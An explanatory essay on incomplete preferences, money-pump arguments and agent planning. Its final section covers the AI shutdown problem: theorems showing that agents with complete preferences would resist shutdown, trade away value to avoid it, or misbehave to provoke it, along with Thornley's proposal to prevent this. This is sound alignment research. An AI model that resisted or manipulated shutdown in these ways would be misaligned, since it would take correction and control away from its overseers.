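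If the agent's preferences are transitive, it never finishes the list with an option it likes less than another one on it. The agent only trades for options it prefers, so anything better than its final choice would also have been better than whatever it held when that option came up, and the agent would have taken it. The order can still change the outcome. The jobs agent ends with A+ if it goes through A, B and A+ in that order, and with B if B comes first, but it never ends with A.

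In the sweetening pump, by contrast, an agent can get A+ only if it has already accepted B. Inertia is safe unless refusing one offer rules out later ones, in which case it can make the agent miss a better outcome.

### The argument for completeness

Neither pump compels the jobs agent to lose anything. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson accepts this about the souring pump, and adds that it would be a poor scheme for an exploiter, who might simply end up having given the agent B in exchange for A. Gustafsson's argument for completeness therefore needs a pump in which rationality requires each step. It starts by deriving a rule of caution from five premises:

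1. If an agent has a gap between A and B, the gap survives some small worsening of either one. Gustafsson treats it as part of the meaning of a gap that this holds for at least one side, and assumes that it then holds for the other.
2. An agent that knows the offers and trades A for B and then B for A- has made an irrational series of choices, because it could have kept A.
3. If a series of choices is irrational, at least one choice in it is irrational, unless the agent's beliefs or preferences already were.
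4. Whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach. Gustafsson calls this decision-tree separability.
5. Whether a choice is rational doesn't depend on what the agent will in fact do later, although it can depend on what the agent expects to do.

Suppose the agent trades twice in the souring pump. By the second and third premises, if its preferences were rational, at least one of the trades was irrational. By the fourth, it can't have been the trade of B for A-, because A was already out of reach and the agent doesn't prefer B to A-. So the mistake was giving up A. By the fifth, giving up A would have been a mistake even if the agent had gone on to keep B. A rational agent must therefore keep A whenever giving it up would leave a choice between a worsened A and something the agent doesn't prefer to that worsened A.

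This rule blocks the souring pump, but it makes the agent vulnerable to a longer one. Let A-- be a worse version of A-, and B- a worse version of B, with a preferential gap between each A job and each B job. The agent has A and receives up to four offers. Accepting any of them ends the series.

1. Trade A for A-.
2. Trade A for A--.
3. Trade A for B.
4. Trade A for B-.

Gustafsson works backward from the last of the four offers to find what a rational agent would do. At the fourth offer, the agent has a gap between A and B-, so it might take either. At the third, accepting gives it B, while refusing might leave it with B- and can't lead to anything it prefers to B, so it accepts out of caution. At the second, the agent is therefore choosing between A-- and B, and might take either. At the first, accepting gives it A-, while refusing might leave it with A-- and can't lead to anything it prefers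 to A-, so it again accepts out of caution. It ends up with A-, though it could have kept A by refusing all four offers.

To turn this result into a case against gaps, Gustafsson assumes that a rational agent reasons backward in this way, at least about points it could reach without an irrational choice, and that knowingly paying for what you could keep for free is irrational. The series of offers need only be possible, not likely. Gustafsson holds that if some preferences would force an agent to be irrational in even one possible situation, they are irrational everywhere, because being rational shouldn't depend on the luck of never meeting an exploiter. And if the gaps persist despite small differences in money, the exploiter can combine many such pumps until the agent would pay a large sum up front to be left alone.

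An agent with inertia turns down all four offers and keeps A, because it prefers A to A- and A-- and does not prefer B or B- to A. If it knows it will do this, it has no reason to accept A- as a precaution. Gustafsson considers a similar agent that is certain to follow a tie-breaking rule, and replies that the derivation of the cautious rule does not rely on any assumption about what the agent expects to do. To block the argument, violating the tie-breaking rule would have to be irrational, which Gustafsson thinks conflicts with separability.

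A defender of inertia can partly answer this by pointing out that the default is a feature of the present choice, so an agent can consult it without considering what it turned down earlier. But the defender would still have to show that leaving the default for an option is irrational when there is a preferential gap between them, not merely that this agent never does it.

The third premise can also be challenged. Gustafsson reports a counterexample from the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz that also applies to the jobs agent. Free time is a reason to trade A for B, and pay is a reason to trade B for A-, but neither is a reason to make the whole series of trades, which replaces A with A-. Gustafsson answers that if no single choice is irrational, the irrationality of the series never gives the agent a reason to stop. People who make plans may find this unconvincing, since a plan is meant to supply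 that reason.

### Keeping to a plan

Resolute choice means making a plan and sticking to it, even when the agent might choose differently if it decided afresh. Edward McClennen gave it a book-length treatment in 1990. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* sorts the literature into six versions and rejects them all. In one, the agent follows its plan even when it prefers not to, which Gustafsson considers plainly irrational. In another, the agent changes its preferences to suit the plan. Gustafsson thinks this supports the money-pump argument, since the agent has given up its original preferences.

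In the milder version, which matters most for gaps, the agent follows its plan unless it prefers to do something else. An agent that traded A for B, intending to stop there, can turn down A- without going against any preference, because it doesn't prefer A- to B.

Thornley proposes a general rule in *There are no coherence theorems* that an agent should never choose an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. An agent that has given up A may keep B but may not take A-. The rule also defeats the pump with four offers. After refusing A-, the agent can't accept A--, and after refusing B, it can't accept B-. So if it refuses A-, it will end up with either A or B. It likes neither of them less than A-, so it no longer has any reason to accept A- as a precaution.

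Thornley proves that the rule never makes an agent act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent has passed up A and now faces X and Y, and that it prefers Y to X. The rule could conflict with this preference only by forbidding Y because Y is worse than A. But then, by transitivity, X would be worse than A too, and the agent would have foreseen this and not passed up A.

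Taken literally, the rule doesn't help in the sweetening pump. It doesn't forbid keeping A at the first offer, because the agent hasn't yet turned down A+. To avoid missing A+, the agent has to compare whole plans before it starts, as the planner does.

In an online exchange about the rule, Gustafsson identified it as the mild version of resolute choice and repeated the objection from separability. Once the agent has B, the objection goes, nothing it can still get is better than A-, so having once been able to keep A gives it no reason to refuse A-. Gustafsson also pointed out that a wish to avoid money pumps can't alone justify the rule, because completing one's preferences would avoid them too. By the same reasoning, if both methods stop the pump, avoiding it is no reason to favour completion, and the whole dispute is about whether past options may matter.

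*Money Pump with Foresight* (2000) accepts that nobody can exploit a resolute agent, but denies that rationality requires resoluteness, on the grounds that rationality may apply to actions one at a time. On this view, an agent with preferential gaps may protect itself by sticking to a plan, but is not irrational if it doesn't.

Completing its preferences to escape one money pump doesn't guarantee an agent protection either, because some ways of filling the gaps may expose it to another. Elga and Gustafsson (2026) argue that, under general conditions, agents averse to bets with unknown odds will give up, for no gain, something they could have kept. Their argument doesn't assume that an agent expects to choose rationally after an irrational choice. The agent unsure about oil could fill its gaps by valuing each ticket at its lowest expected utility, which would give it complete preferences but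 also make it averse to unknown odds.

### Acting on a whim

There are alternatives to inertia besides planning. *Decision making under indeterminacy* links unsettled states of mind to action through two rules, Caprice and Randomize. Under a rule like Caprice, an agent torn between rankings may act on whichever it likes. The jobs agent could choose by pay today and by free time tomorrow. Without looking ahead, it could lose in the souring pump, just as the random agent does. If it looks ahead, it has to count its own future whims as part of each option.

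Suppose a capricious agent expects to be equally likely to choose B or A+ at the second step of the sweetening pump. Giving up A then means accepting an even chance of B or A+, which averages 2 for pay and 3 for free time. A scores 3 and 1, so the agent has a preferential gap between keeping A and giving it up. Keeping A is therefore no mistake by its preferences over these gambles. A critic can reply that the agent could have decided to take A+. The agent can deny that it made a mistake only by treating its future choice as outside its control.

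An agent that is unsure what it will be offered has a better excuse for keeping A. Let p be the probability that the firm offers A+ to someone who has taken B, and suppose the agent knows it would accept. Giving up A then yields an average of 4p for pay and 4 - 2p for free time. The free time is always more than A's 1, but the pay reaches A's 3 only when p is at least 0.75. The agent therefore prefers to give up A if p is at least 0.75, and has a preferential gap between giving up A and keeping it if p is lower. An agent that keeps A when p is 0.5 has done nothing wrong by its own preferences, even if it later learns that the firm would have offered it A+.

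Gustafsson concludes that forgoing a benefit isn't a sign of irrationality in the way that being exploitable is. *Money-Pump Arguments* describes an infinite series of offers, each adding a little money, in which anyone who accepts them all must give everything back and pay extra. An agent that prefers more money has to stop somewhere, and wherever it stops, it forgoes a sure benefit. By Gustafsson's standard, the sweetening pump is no argument against gaps or inertia. But this defence is weaker when there are only two known offers, because the agent could have reached A+ and stopped.

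### Irrational, or unlikely to last?

Gustafsson concludes that rationality requires complete preferences. Writers on AI safety have often wanted to predict instead that sufficiently advanced AI systems will act like expected-utility maximizers because any other system would throw away things it values. Thornley argues in *There are no coherence theorems* that this prediction needs a different version of separability. Past options must in fact have no effect on the choices of advanced AI systems, which is a different claim from saying that they *shouldn't* affect a rational agent's choices. The version needed for the prediction is false of any advanced system that follows Thornley's rule.

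In the later paper on shutdown, Thornley says it matters little whether resolute choice is irrational in the philosophers' sense. If developers can train an AI to make plans and keep to them, money pumps give it no reason to complete its preferences in advance. Gustafsson sees no reason why the principles of rational choice should be less plausible for artificial agents than for others. That may be right about how such agents ought to choose, but it doesn't tell us whether they will follow those principles.

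Gustafsson's claim that preferences are irrational if they would fail in even one possible situation also doesn't support the prediction. A system that never meets the four offers loses nothing by having gaps. Training would push a system to fill its gaps only if they made it do worse in situations that come up, and only if there were no easier fix, such as a rule against accepting an option worse than one it has turned down.

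Rohin Shah objected to the title of Thornley's essay and gave a small theorem of the kind the title seemed to deny. If an agent can name the price it would pay for any switch between two worlds, and nobody can money-pump it, its preferences contain no cycles. Shah acknowledged that the theorem assumes completeness, since the agent has a price for every switch. Thornley accepted the theorem but replied that having no cycles is a much weaker condition than maximizing expected utility. They eventually agreed that an agent must be representable as an expected-utility maximizer if its preferences are complete and it never follows a dominated strategy, and that the completeness condition is open to doubt.

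Gustafsson's money-pump arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness, so they can't be used against an agent with preferential gaps until someone has shown that its preferences must be complete. The commenter Habryka found completeness quite reasonable and challenged Thornley to describe a powerful, economically useful system that lacks it. Thornley's proposal for an AI with no preference about when it shuts down is an attempt to describe such a system.

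A capable system is more likely to lose its inertia than its preferential gaps. If it holds A by default and knows that it can reach A+ only through B, its preference for A+ over A gives it a reason to stop refusing B. It can act on that reason by planning ahead, without ranking B against A.

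## Would an agent with incomplete preferences choose to complete them?

An agent could complete its preferences instead of planning around the gaps in them. *Why Not Subagents?* argues that doing so would better satisfy the preferences the agent already has, and that the agent would therefore do it if it could bind or rewrite itself. On this view, a capable agent might start with incomplete preferences but wouldn't keep them.

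Wentworth credits the idea to the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, who had argued with him about markets. In one example, a market consists of Alice and Bob and accepts a deal only if neither objects. Alice blocks a deal that would cost her one pepper and give Bob two mushrooms, and Bob blocks a deal that would give Alice three peppers and cost him two mushrooms. Wentworth took such refusals to show that a group of agents needn't act like an agent. Soares replied that competent traders would accept both deals and then have Alice give Bob a pepper, leaving each of them one pepper better off. Wentworth objected that the organs of a body don't make side deals like this. Soares agreed that many existing systems pass up guaranteed gains, but he was talking about agents that are smart enough to notice the gains and want them.

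### The pizza contract

Wentworth and Lorell develop the argument with the two friends who order pizza together, whom they call John and David after themselves. These are the friends' utilities:

| Friend | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Two friends, John and David, share a pizza. Someone offers three times to swap it for another picked at random, and either friend can veto each swap. If they have mushroom, John vetoes anchovy because his utility would fall from 2 to 1. If they have anchovy, David vetoes pepperoni because his utility would fall from 3 to 2. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. Mushroom, anchovy and pepperoni therefore form the same pattern as A, B and A+.

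Before any offers arrive, the friends sign a contract. John gives up his veto on swapping mushroom for anchovy, and David gives up his on swapping anchovy for pepperoni. The pair now has a complete ranking: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese.

The contract can be a bad deal for one of them, depending on which offers are common. Suppose one offer remains, and the friends are equally likely to have mushroom or anchovy when it arrives. If they have mushroom, the offer has a 10% chance of being anchovy. If they have anchovy, it has a 40% chance of being pepperoni. The contract then moves 5 percentage points of probability from mushroom to anchovy and 20 points from anchovy to pepperoni. John's expected utility rises by 0.35, but David's falls by 0.1, so David won't sign.

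Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomizing. As soon as the friends sign, a random draw determines whether each loses his veto. In this example, John always loses his, and David loses his with probability 1/4. Now 5 percentage points of probability move into anchovy and 5 move out, so anchovy is as likely as before. The only net change is a shift of 5 points from mushroom to pepperoni, which raises each friend's expected utility by 0.05.

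Such a balance always exists if both swaps have some chance of coming up. The frequency of anchovy rises continuously with the probability that John loses his veto and falls continuously with the probability that David loses his. If anchovy becomes more common when both are certain to lose their vetoes, the friends can lower John's probability until anchovy is as common as before, and if it becomes less common, they can lower David's.

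Wentworth and Lorell call an agent's preferences "strongly incomplete" if they include three options where the agent prefers one to another but has no preference between either of them and the third. They argue that such an agent can always complete its preferences, perhaps at random, in a way that only shifts probability from worse options to better ones. If there is no such trio, the options sort into groups, with no preferences within a group and consistent preferences between groups, and assigning each group a number gives a utility function. So the only preferences that no contract could improve are those of a utility maximizer. They pose this as a challenge to economists. If a market has no single utility function, somebody could in principle earn a fee by arranging the missing contract.

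### What the contract needs

When trading, the friends never give up a pizza for one that either of them likes less in the hope of a better one later, but they write a contract purely for the sake of later trades. Wentworth and Lorell call this "inconsistent myopia" and admit that it is odd in a single agent. It makes more sense if the foresight comes from outside, such as when a designer, evolution or a training process shapes an agent that then acts on its preferences one step at a time. If the friends also looked ahead while trading, the value of a pizza would depend on what they might later swap it for. That value would change as time ran out or as they learned about the offers, so they would need to agree on a policy and not just a fixed ranking.

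They also need to agree about how likely each offer is. If David expects far more pepperoni offers than John does, there may be no pair of probabilities that both will accept, though they might then gain by betting on their disagreement.

Both halves of the swap also have to be possible. A commenter on *Why Not Subagents?* imagined that John is in prison and David is dead. The pair would gain by moving first to "John dead, David alive" and then to "John free, David dead", but both moves require reviving someone, which is impossible. Another commenter attributed the problem to a trade that has no chance of coming up, and Wentworth agreed. He said the agent can still complete its preferences in such a case, but is indifferent to doing so because the added preference never affects anything.

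Randomizing also wastes some opportunities. One commenter supposed that offers of pepperoni for anchovy come three times as often as offers of anchovy for mushroom, so that David loses his veto with probability 1/3. If one offer of each kind then arrives in the right order, the friends get from mushroom to pepperoni only a third of the time. Wentworth replied that any contract that improves on having none, even if it isn't the best one, shows that the original preferences are unstable.

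A larger omission is that the argument doesn't address gambles. The contract gives the friends a complete ranking of toppings, but expected utility theory also requires their preferences over gambles to satisfy independence and continuity. When a reader asked about independence, Wentworth said he hadn't looked into it. The reader suspected that the commitments that make the preferences complete might violate independence, but nobody in the exchange settled the question.

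### Planning instead of completing

Thornley replied in the same comments that the friends lose out only because they apply their vetoes to one offer at a time. An agent that compares whole series of trades, as the planner does in the sweetening pump, accepts anchovy when it knows that pepperoni will follow. It already has the gain that the contract would bring, so the contract adds nothing. An agent that can't see the later offer does miss the pepperoni, but it doesn't know this, so it has no motive to change its preferences. Thornley compares it to someone who doesn't buy a lottery ticket, unaware that it would have won.

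That leaves the case in which a far-sighted designer sets the preferences of a short-sighted agent. Thornley accepts that the designer might want to complete them, but only if some series of offers are likelier than others. Suppose two series are equally likely. In one, taking B opens the way to A+, and in the other, keeping A opens the way to B+. An agent that keeps A with probability *p* misses an improvement with probability

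*0.5p + 0.5(1 - p) = 0.5,*

whatever *p* is, so fixing its choice in advance achieves nothing. If the first series has a probability of 0.6 and the second 0.4, making the agent always take B lowers the chance of a miss to 0.4. To get any lower, the designer would have to give the agent foresight, and then it could plan.

Commitments can also help agents with complete preferences. A short-sighted agent that refuses to move from A to the worse option A- will miss an A+ that it can reach only through A-, and a far-sighted designer would make the agent accept that move. Thornley suspects that the pizza example shows more about the value of commitments than about gaps.

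Wentworth answered that an agent can look ahead and still not know what it will be offered. When somebody offers to trade the friends anchovy for their mushroom, they can't tell whether anyone will later offer pepperoni. He thought small decision trees, in which the agent knows every future offer, are a poor model of the world because they implicitly assign most trades zero probability.

Thornley extended the rule to uncertain offers. The agent predicts what it would do at each later point, even where it would choose at random, to work out what gamble each present option amounts to. If it has a preferential gap between A and the gamble, as it can in the earlier example of a firm that may or may not offer A+ to someone who has taken B, neither choice is a mistake. The same method works for larger, more complicated decision trees.

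This works for an agent that already has A, but less well for one that chooses a policy before it knows where it will start. Suppose the jobs agent faces the friends' odds. It has a 50% chance of starting with A and a 50% chance of starting with B, and it then receives at most one relevant offer. If it has A, there is a 10% chance that it will be offered B. If it has B, there is a 40% chance that it will be offered A+.

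| Policy | Average pay | Average free time |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse both swaps | 1.50 | 2.50 |
| Accept only B for A | 1.35 | 2.65 |
| Accept only A+ for B | 2.30 | 2.10 |
| Accept both | 2.15 | 2.25 |
| Always accept B for A, and accept A+ for B one time in four | 1.55 | 2.55 |

None of the first four policies beats another on both scores, but the fifth, the friends' contract, beats refusing both swaps. An agent that follows Thornley's rule, plans this early and is willing to toss coins will therefore give up inertia and choose this policy or another undominated one. It will then behave as Wentworth and Lorell predicted, without needing to sign anything or change its preferences.

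Thornley also conceded that a planner has no reason to refuse completion. Turning its gaps into preferences would never make it do anything it now disprefers, so it may not care whether the gaps stay. Wentworth had noticed the same thing about Thornley's examples, in which the agent is indifferent between its old preferences and the completed ones. Another commenter argued that adding a simple tie-breaking rule would turn an agent with gaps into one without them, so its preferences might become complete by accident.

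The planner's choice could depend on whether completing its preferences would leave it worse off. If filling the gaps took 0.1 off both the pay and the free time of whatever job it ended up with, it would refuse, because it could follow the same plan without that loss. If filling them took nothing away, its preferences would allow it.

### Dynamic Strong Maximality

Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* sets out to prove that planning is enough. Its proofs build on a rule for single choices that Bradley calls Strong Maximality in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015). Under this rule, the agent first eliminates every option that it likes less than some other option. It then eliminates any option that it regards as equally good as one already eliminated. The second step changes nothing for an agent with transitive preferences, like the jobs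 agent. It matters for agents that meet only a weaker condition, Suzumura consistency, which forbids any cycle of "at least as good" rankings that contains a strict preference. Bradley shows that the rule always leaves the agent something to choose if and only if its preferences meet this condition.

Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, applies this to plans. At any point in a series of choices, a plan is permissible if it meets two conditions:

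- it is strongly maximal among the plans that the agent can still carry out;
- no other plan that meets the first condition was more choiceworthy at an earlier point.

At the start of the souring pump, the agent rules out ending with A- because it could keep A. It may plan to end with either A or B. Once it has B, both B and A- meet the first condition, but the second condition excludes A- because, of the two, only B was acceptable at the start. At the start of the sweetening pump, the agent rules out keeping A because it can reach A+.

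The main theorems concern an agent with Suzumura-consistent preferences:

- **Known offers.** Suppose the agent knows every offer and looks afresh at its remaining plans each time it chooses. Then a plan is permissible at the start if and only if the rest of it is permissible at each later point that the plan leads to. The agent can reach all the outcomes that were strongly maximal at the start, and no others.
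- **Chance events.** The same equivalence holds when chance events intervene, given three assumptions. The agent values a plan by what it would do after each event, weighted by the event's probability; its preferences don't change; and the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards.
- **Backward reasoning.** If the agent works backward from its last choice, and considers each possibility separately where several are permissible, it reaches a strongly maximal outcome when it knows every offer. With chance events, the equivalence holds even without the third assumption.

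The last result requires the rule's second condition. Petersen proves that an agent that reasons backward using Strong Maximality alone can still end up with an outcome it likes less than one it could have had.

These theorems refute the claim that an agent must maximize a utility function to avoid dominated plans. When a reader asked where Wentworth and Lorell went wrong, Petersen pointed to their assumptions that the agent looks only one step ahead and that it leaves a default only for something it prefers. Their argument therefore counts against agents that do both, but having incomplete preferences doesn't require an agent to do either.

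### Trammelling

An agent can avoid dominated plans and still come to behave as though it had no gaps in its preferences. After enough choices, its earlier decisions might restrict it so much that it always chooses the same one of two options it once left unranked. Petersen calls this the trammelling concern, where trammelling means that repeated choice shrinks the set of options the agent is permitted to take.

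Petersen argues that there is no trammelling in this sense when the agent knows what offers may come. The agent starts by choosing a single plan that covers every contingency, and any permissible plan stays permissible as the agent carries it out. Petersen gives the example of a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking towards the water, we can predict where it will end up, but it was free to walk towards the hay instead.

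The argument doesn't cover an agent that gets offers it had never considered. For these cases, Petersen assumes no chance events and proves three further results. If the surprise only rearranges outcomes the agent already knew were available, its choice among the permissible ones stays as open as before. If the surprise brings new outcomes, some trammelling is possible. For instance, an agent that chose B over A and is then unexpectedly offered A- must keep B, because it knowingly passed up A, which it prefers to A-. It now reliably chooses B over A- even though it has a preferential gap between them.

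The other two results limit how far this can go. If preferences are transitive, the choice stays open among any available outcomes that the agent can't compare with each other, provided it prefers no other outcome, available or not, to any of them. If comparability is also transitive, outcomes fall into classes, and the agent can compare two outcomes if and only if they are in the same class. The agent's choice is then sure to stay open among at least as many outcomes as there are classes. The five jobs form two classes, whose best members are A+ and B+. However many surprises the agent has had, it can still take either job whenever both are available.

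However, the assumption about comparability is demanding. If we add a sixth job, C, that scores 2.4 for both pay and free time, the agent can compare C with A-, and A- with A, but not C with A. The jobs then no longer fall into classes, so the last theorem doesn't apply. The assumption suits globally incomplete preferences much better, because with those preferences improving an outcome never makes it comparable with an outcome of another class.

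Wentworth doubted that the definition captures the worry. As he understood the rule, the agent somehow picks a plan at the start and then behaves as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan. In his words, this "just frontloads all the trammelling". Petersen answered that the agent had several permissible plans when it picked, and that picking one did not make the others impermissible. But Wentworth was concerned with the preferences revealed by what the agent actually does, and the fact that it might have done something else does little to address that concern.

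### Is the planner a utility maximizer after all?

Jeremy Gillen, another AI safety researcher, used this to object to the whole project. In the discussion of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, he argued that if an agent with complete preferences could have produced the same actions, designers may as well build that agent. They would have to be content with any plan that the agent with incomplete preferences might pick, so they could choose one set of complete preferences themselves instead of leaving the agent to choose arbitrarily just before it starts.

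A mathematical result supports Gillen if the agent can randomize. With finitely many plans and finitely many utility functions, every undominated plan maximizes some weighted sum of those functions, with positive weights. For example, if the agent cares about pay and free time, each plan is a point on a graph, with its average pay on one axis and its average free time on the other. The agent can reach any point on the line between two plans by tossing a weighted coin to choose between them, so the points it can reach fill a polygon with no dents. An undominated plan lies on the upper right boundary, where more of one score means less of the other. A straight line can touch the boundary there without cutting into the polygon, and the slope of that line gives the weights.

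Among the original five jobs, only A+ and B+ are undominated. The boundary is a straight line from A+ (pay 4, free time 2) to B+ (pay 1, free time 5), and pay and free time add up to 6 at every point on it. An agent that tosses a coin between the two therefore acts like one that maximizes pay plus free time and is indifferent between the jobs. If it takes A+, its choice fits any weighting that counts pay at least as much as free time.

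The same holds for the policies with uncertain offers. The friends' contract maximizes pay plus twice free time, which scores A at 5 and both B and A+ at 8. An agent that maximizes this sum always swaps A for B and is indifferent to how often it swaps B for A+. No weighting explains refusing both swaps, because refusing to swap A for B requires pay to count at least as much as free time, while refusing to swap B for A+ requires free time to count at least twice as much as pay.

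Without randomization the result fails, as job C shows. Suppose employers offer the agent A+, B+ and C. C gives more free time than A+ and more pay than B+, so it is undominated and the agent may take it. A weighted sum ranks C above A+ only if free time counts more than four times as much as pay, and above B+ only if pay counts almost twice as much as free time. No weighting meets both conditions. But if the agent can toss a fair coin between A+ and B+, C is dominated, because the toss averages 2.5 for pay and 3.5 for free time, which beats C on both.

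Other utility functions do select C. One assigns each job the lower of its two scores, which is 2.4 for C, 2 for A+ and 1 for B+. However, that function also ranks C above the coin toss, which it scores at 1.5, while the jobs agent prefers the toss. The function therefore explains the choice of C from the three jobs but doesn't complete the agent's preferences over gambles.

Almost any agent can find a coin to flip, so C stays permissible only for an agent that doesn't rank gambles by their averages. Statewise Maximality would allow this. Under this principle, an agent need not prefer one gamble to another if, however things turn out, it wouldn't prefer the first gamble's outcome to the second's. Whichever way the coin lands, the agent doesn't prefer the resulting job to C, so it may keep C. Francis and Gustafsson argue against this principle in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*.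 The principle conflicts with Stochastic Dominance, which requires an agent to prefer a gamble that gives it the same chances of better outcomes.

The conflict can arise with a single coin flip. One gamble gives A+ on heads and B+ on tails, and another gives B on heads and A on tails. The first offers the same chances of better jobs, but the agent has a preferential gap between A+ and B on heads, and between B+ and A on tails. Statewise Maximality therefore lets the agent not prefer the first gamble, which seems hard to defend if the agent cares only about which job it gets. Anyone who rejects the principle for that reason loses the easiest way to keep C.

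### One problem or many

Petersen replied to Gillen that a utility function constructed after an agent has chosen doesn't predict what the agent will do next. Suppose the agent takes B from a menu of A, A+ and B. Indifference between A+ and B would explain that choice, but it would also imply that the agent will always take B+ from a menu of A+, B and B+, since B+ is better than B and so better than A+. An agent with incomplete preferences might take A+. Incomplete preferences correctly predict that the agent will avoid the dominated job in both cases, and they don't predict which of the other two it will take.

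The answer depends on whether the agent treats its choices as parts of one problem. Suppose the agent will hold two half-time jobs (an example adapted from Petersen). It chooses the first job from A and B+ and the second from A+ and B, and it cares about the pair's total pay and total free time.

| First job | Second job | Total pay | Total free time | Permissible if planned together? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
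| A | A+ | 7 | 3 | Yes |
| B+ | A+ | 5 | 7 | Yes |
| B+ | B | 1 | 9 | Yes |
| A | B | 3 | 5 | No |

If the agent knows about both choices in advance, it rules out A with B, because B+ with A+ is better on both totals. Each of the other three pairs maximizes some weighted sum, as the theorem requires, but no single weighting allows all three. A with A+ requires pay to count at least twice as much as free time, and B+ with B requires the reverse. If an observer ran the same problem repeatedly, the agent might pick a different pair each time, and the observer would have to change the weights to fit its choices. A maximizer that was indifferent between the pairs would also vary, but it would stop if one of the pairs were slightly improved.

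If the second choice comes as a surprise, the agent may take A from the first menu and B from the second. No single weighting of pay and free time justifies both choices, because the first makes sense only if pay counts at least twice as much as free time, and the second only if free time counts at least twice as much as pay. The agent ends up with less of both than it could have had, though it could not have foreseen this. If the jobs belonged to separate problems and their scores were never added together, the same two choices would not leave it worse off.

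A default can settle which plan the agent picks in each problem. In another comment on Petersen's theorems, a reader suggested that the agent could break ties by aiming for the best outcome it can compare with its starting point. If it started with A, it would go through B to reach A+, but if it started with B, it would turn down A+ and keep B. This agent plans, so it doesn't miss A+ as an inertial agent does, but its starting point still determines which type of job it ends up with. An observer who saw it start only from A would take it for a maximizer that cares mostly about pay, while one who saw it start only from B would think it cared mostly about free time.

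Gillen's charge therefore holds for an agent that plans its whole life at once, knows the odds of everything it might face and is willing to toss coins. Such an agent acts on one set of weights throughout, even if nothing in its preferences determined which set. An agent that keeps meeting choices it hadn't foreseen has to pick again each time, and unless it has a reason to keep the old weights, its new plan may fit different weights.

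## Is an AI with no preference about when it is shut down an expected-utility maximizer in disguise?

Gillen argued that designers may as well build a utility maximizer as an agent with gaps in its preferences, since both could take the same actions. Thornley's proposed AI is a good test of that argument because its gaps, which lie between possible lives of different lengths, are meant to leave it with no reason to resist shutdown. In the choices it would actually face, the AI turns out to have complete preferences, but they aren't those of an expected-utility maximizer.

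### Why completeness makes shutdown hard

In 2015 the AI safety researcher Nate Soares and colleagues posed the shutdown problem, which is to design an AI that shuts down whenever someone presses a shutdown button, leaves the decision to press it to people, and is still good at its work. Some systems don't resist shutdown because they know too little. Thornley gives the example of DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero, which doesn't know that people could shut it down and couldn't stop them if it did. An AI that understands its situation and can act in the world usually has a reason to resist shutdown, because it can achieve more of its goals by staying on.

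Thornley proved three theorems about such agents. In the first, an agent can leave the shutdown button alone, try to stop anyone from pressing it, or try to get someone to press it. If the agent prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, it reliably tries to prevent a press, and if it prefers what it expects to happen after a press, it reliably tries to cause one. Designers want neither behavior. An AI that seeks shutdown is less useful, and Thornley notes that it might misbehave on purpose to make people press the button.

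The first theorem assumes that the agent looks at least one step ahead, that its preferences meet standard consistency conditions such as transitivity, and that it doesn't intrinsically care whether it has tampered with the button. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects to the last assumption. A dog may want to eat something off the pavement but still drop it when its owner asks. Similarly, an AI that respects people's wishes may prefer to keep running until someone asks it to stop, and then prefer to stop. The request also gives it evidence that continuing could do great harm. This objection is fair if training has made the AI respect people's wishes, but Thornley offers incomplete preferences as a further safeguard in case training has failed to do that.

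The second theorem shows why completeness matters. Suppose an AI's task is to discover facts, and it can discover zero to five of them in either a short life or a long one. It prefers more facts to fewer when the lives are equally long. There are 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one. If the AI's preferences are complete and transitive, it can lack a preference in at most six of these pairs. For example, if it is indifferent between a short life with three facts and a long life with two, one more fact in either life creates a preference. So in at least 30 of the pairs, it prefers either to shut down early or to shut down late. It has a reason to interfere with the shutdown button unless it is exactly indifferent between the two lives, a condition Thornley compares to a knife edge.

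The third theorem shows that such an agent will sometimes give something up to influence the button. Suppose the AI is patient enough to give up one fact today for three more tomorrow, and it prefers a two-day life to one that ends tonight. By transitivity, it also prefers the two-day life with that trade to the life that ends tonight, so it would give up a fact today to avoid shutdown tonight. If it instead prefers the life that ends tonight, then by a similar argument it would in some cases give something up to cause shutdown. If it is indifferent, both arguments apply. More patient agents will give up more, and patience is part of what makes an agent useful.

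Designers can escape the theorems only by building an AI that violates at least one of the theorems' assumptions. Stuart Armstrong proposed a utility function with a correcting term that always keeps the AI indifferent about the shutdown button. The AI's preferences between two options would then depend on what else was available. Soares and colleagues found several ways such an AI could still be unsafe to shut down. Thornley's proposal gives up completeness instead.

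### From lives to gambles

Thornley calls a possible life of an agent a trajectory, and proposes a condition called Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). An agent that satisfies POST has preferences between many trajectories of the same length, but none between trajectories of different lengths. Its preferences within each length hardly matter for shutdown. Thornley's main example is an AI that cares only about making paperclips, a standard illustration in AI safety of a machine with the wrong goal.

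Thornley defines a lack of preference as random choice, so training an AI to satisfy POST means training it to vary the length of its life at random. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2025) did this with simple agents. Outside training, an AI rarely chooses between two lives of known length. Resisting shutdown might give it a 99% chance of a long life and allowing shutdown a 1% chance, so both options are gambles that could lead to either length. POST doesn't cover gambles, so it doesn't imply that the AI would choose at random between these options, which would be dangerous because it would sometimes resist. Thornley needs further conditions to extend POST to gambles.

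The first step is to show that the agent has a preference between two gambles only if exactly the same lengths are possible under both. This follows from POST and three conditions:

- **Negative Dominance.** If the agent prefers one gamble to another, it prefers some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second.
- **Acyclicity.** The agent's preferences never run in a circle.
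- **Non-Arbitrariness.** If the agent has any preferences between gambles whose possible lengths only partly overlap, it has them in the clearest cases. In these, the first gamble is very likely to give a life that the agent prefers, and it never gives one that the agent likes less.

Negative Dominance covers pairs of gambles whose outcomes have no length in common. The agent has no preference between any outcome of one and any outcome of the other, so it can't prefer either gamble to the other.

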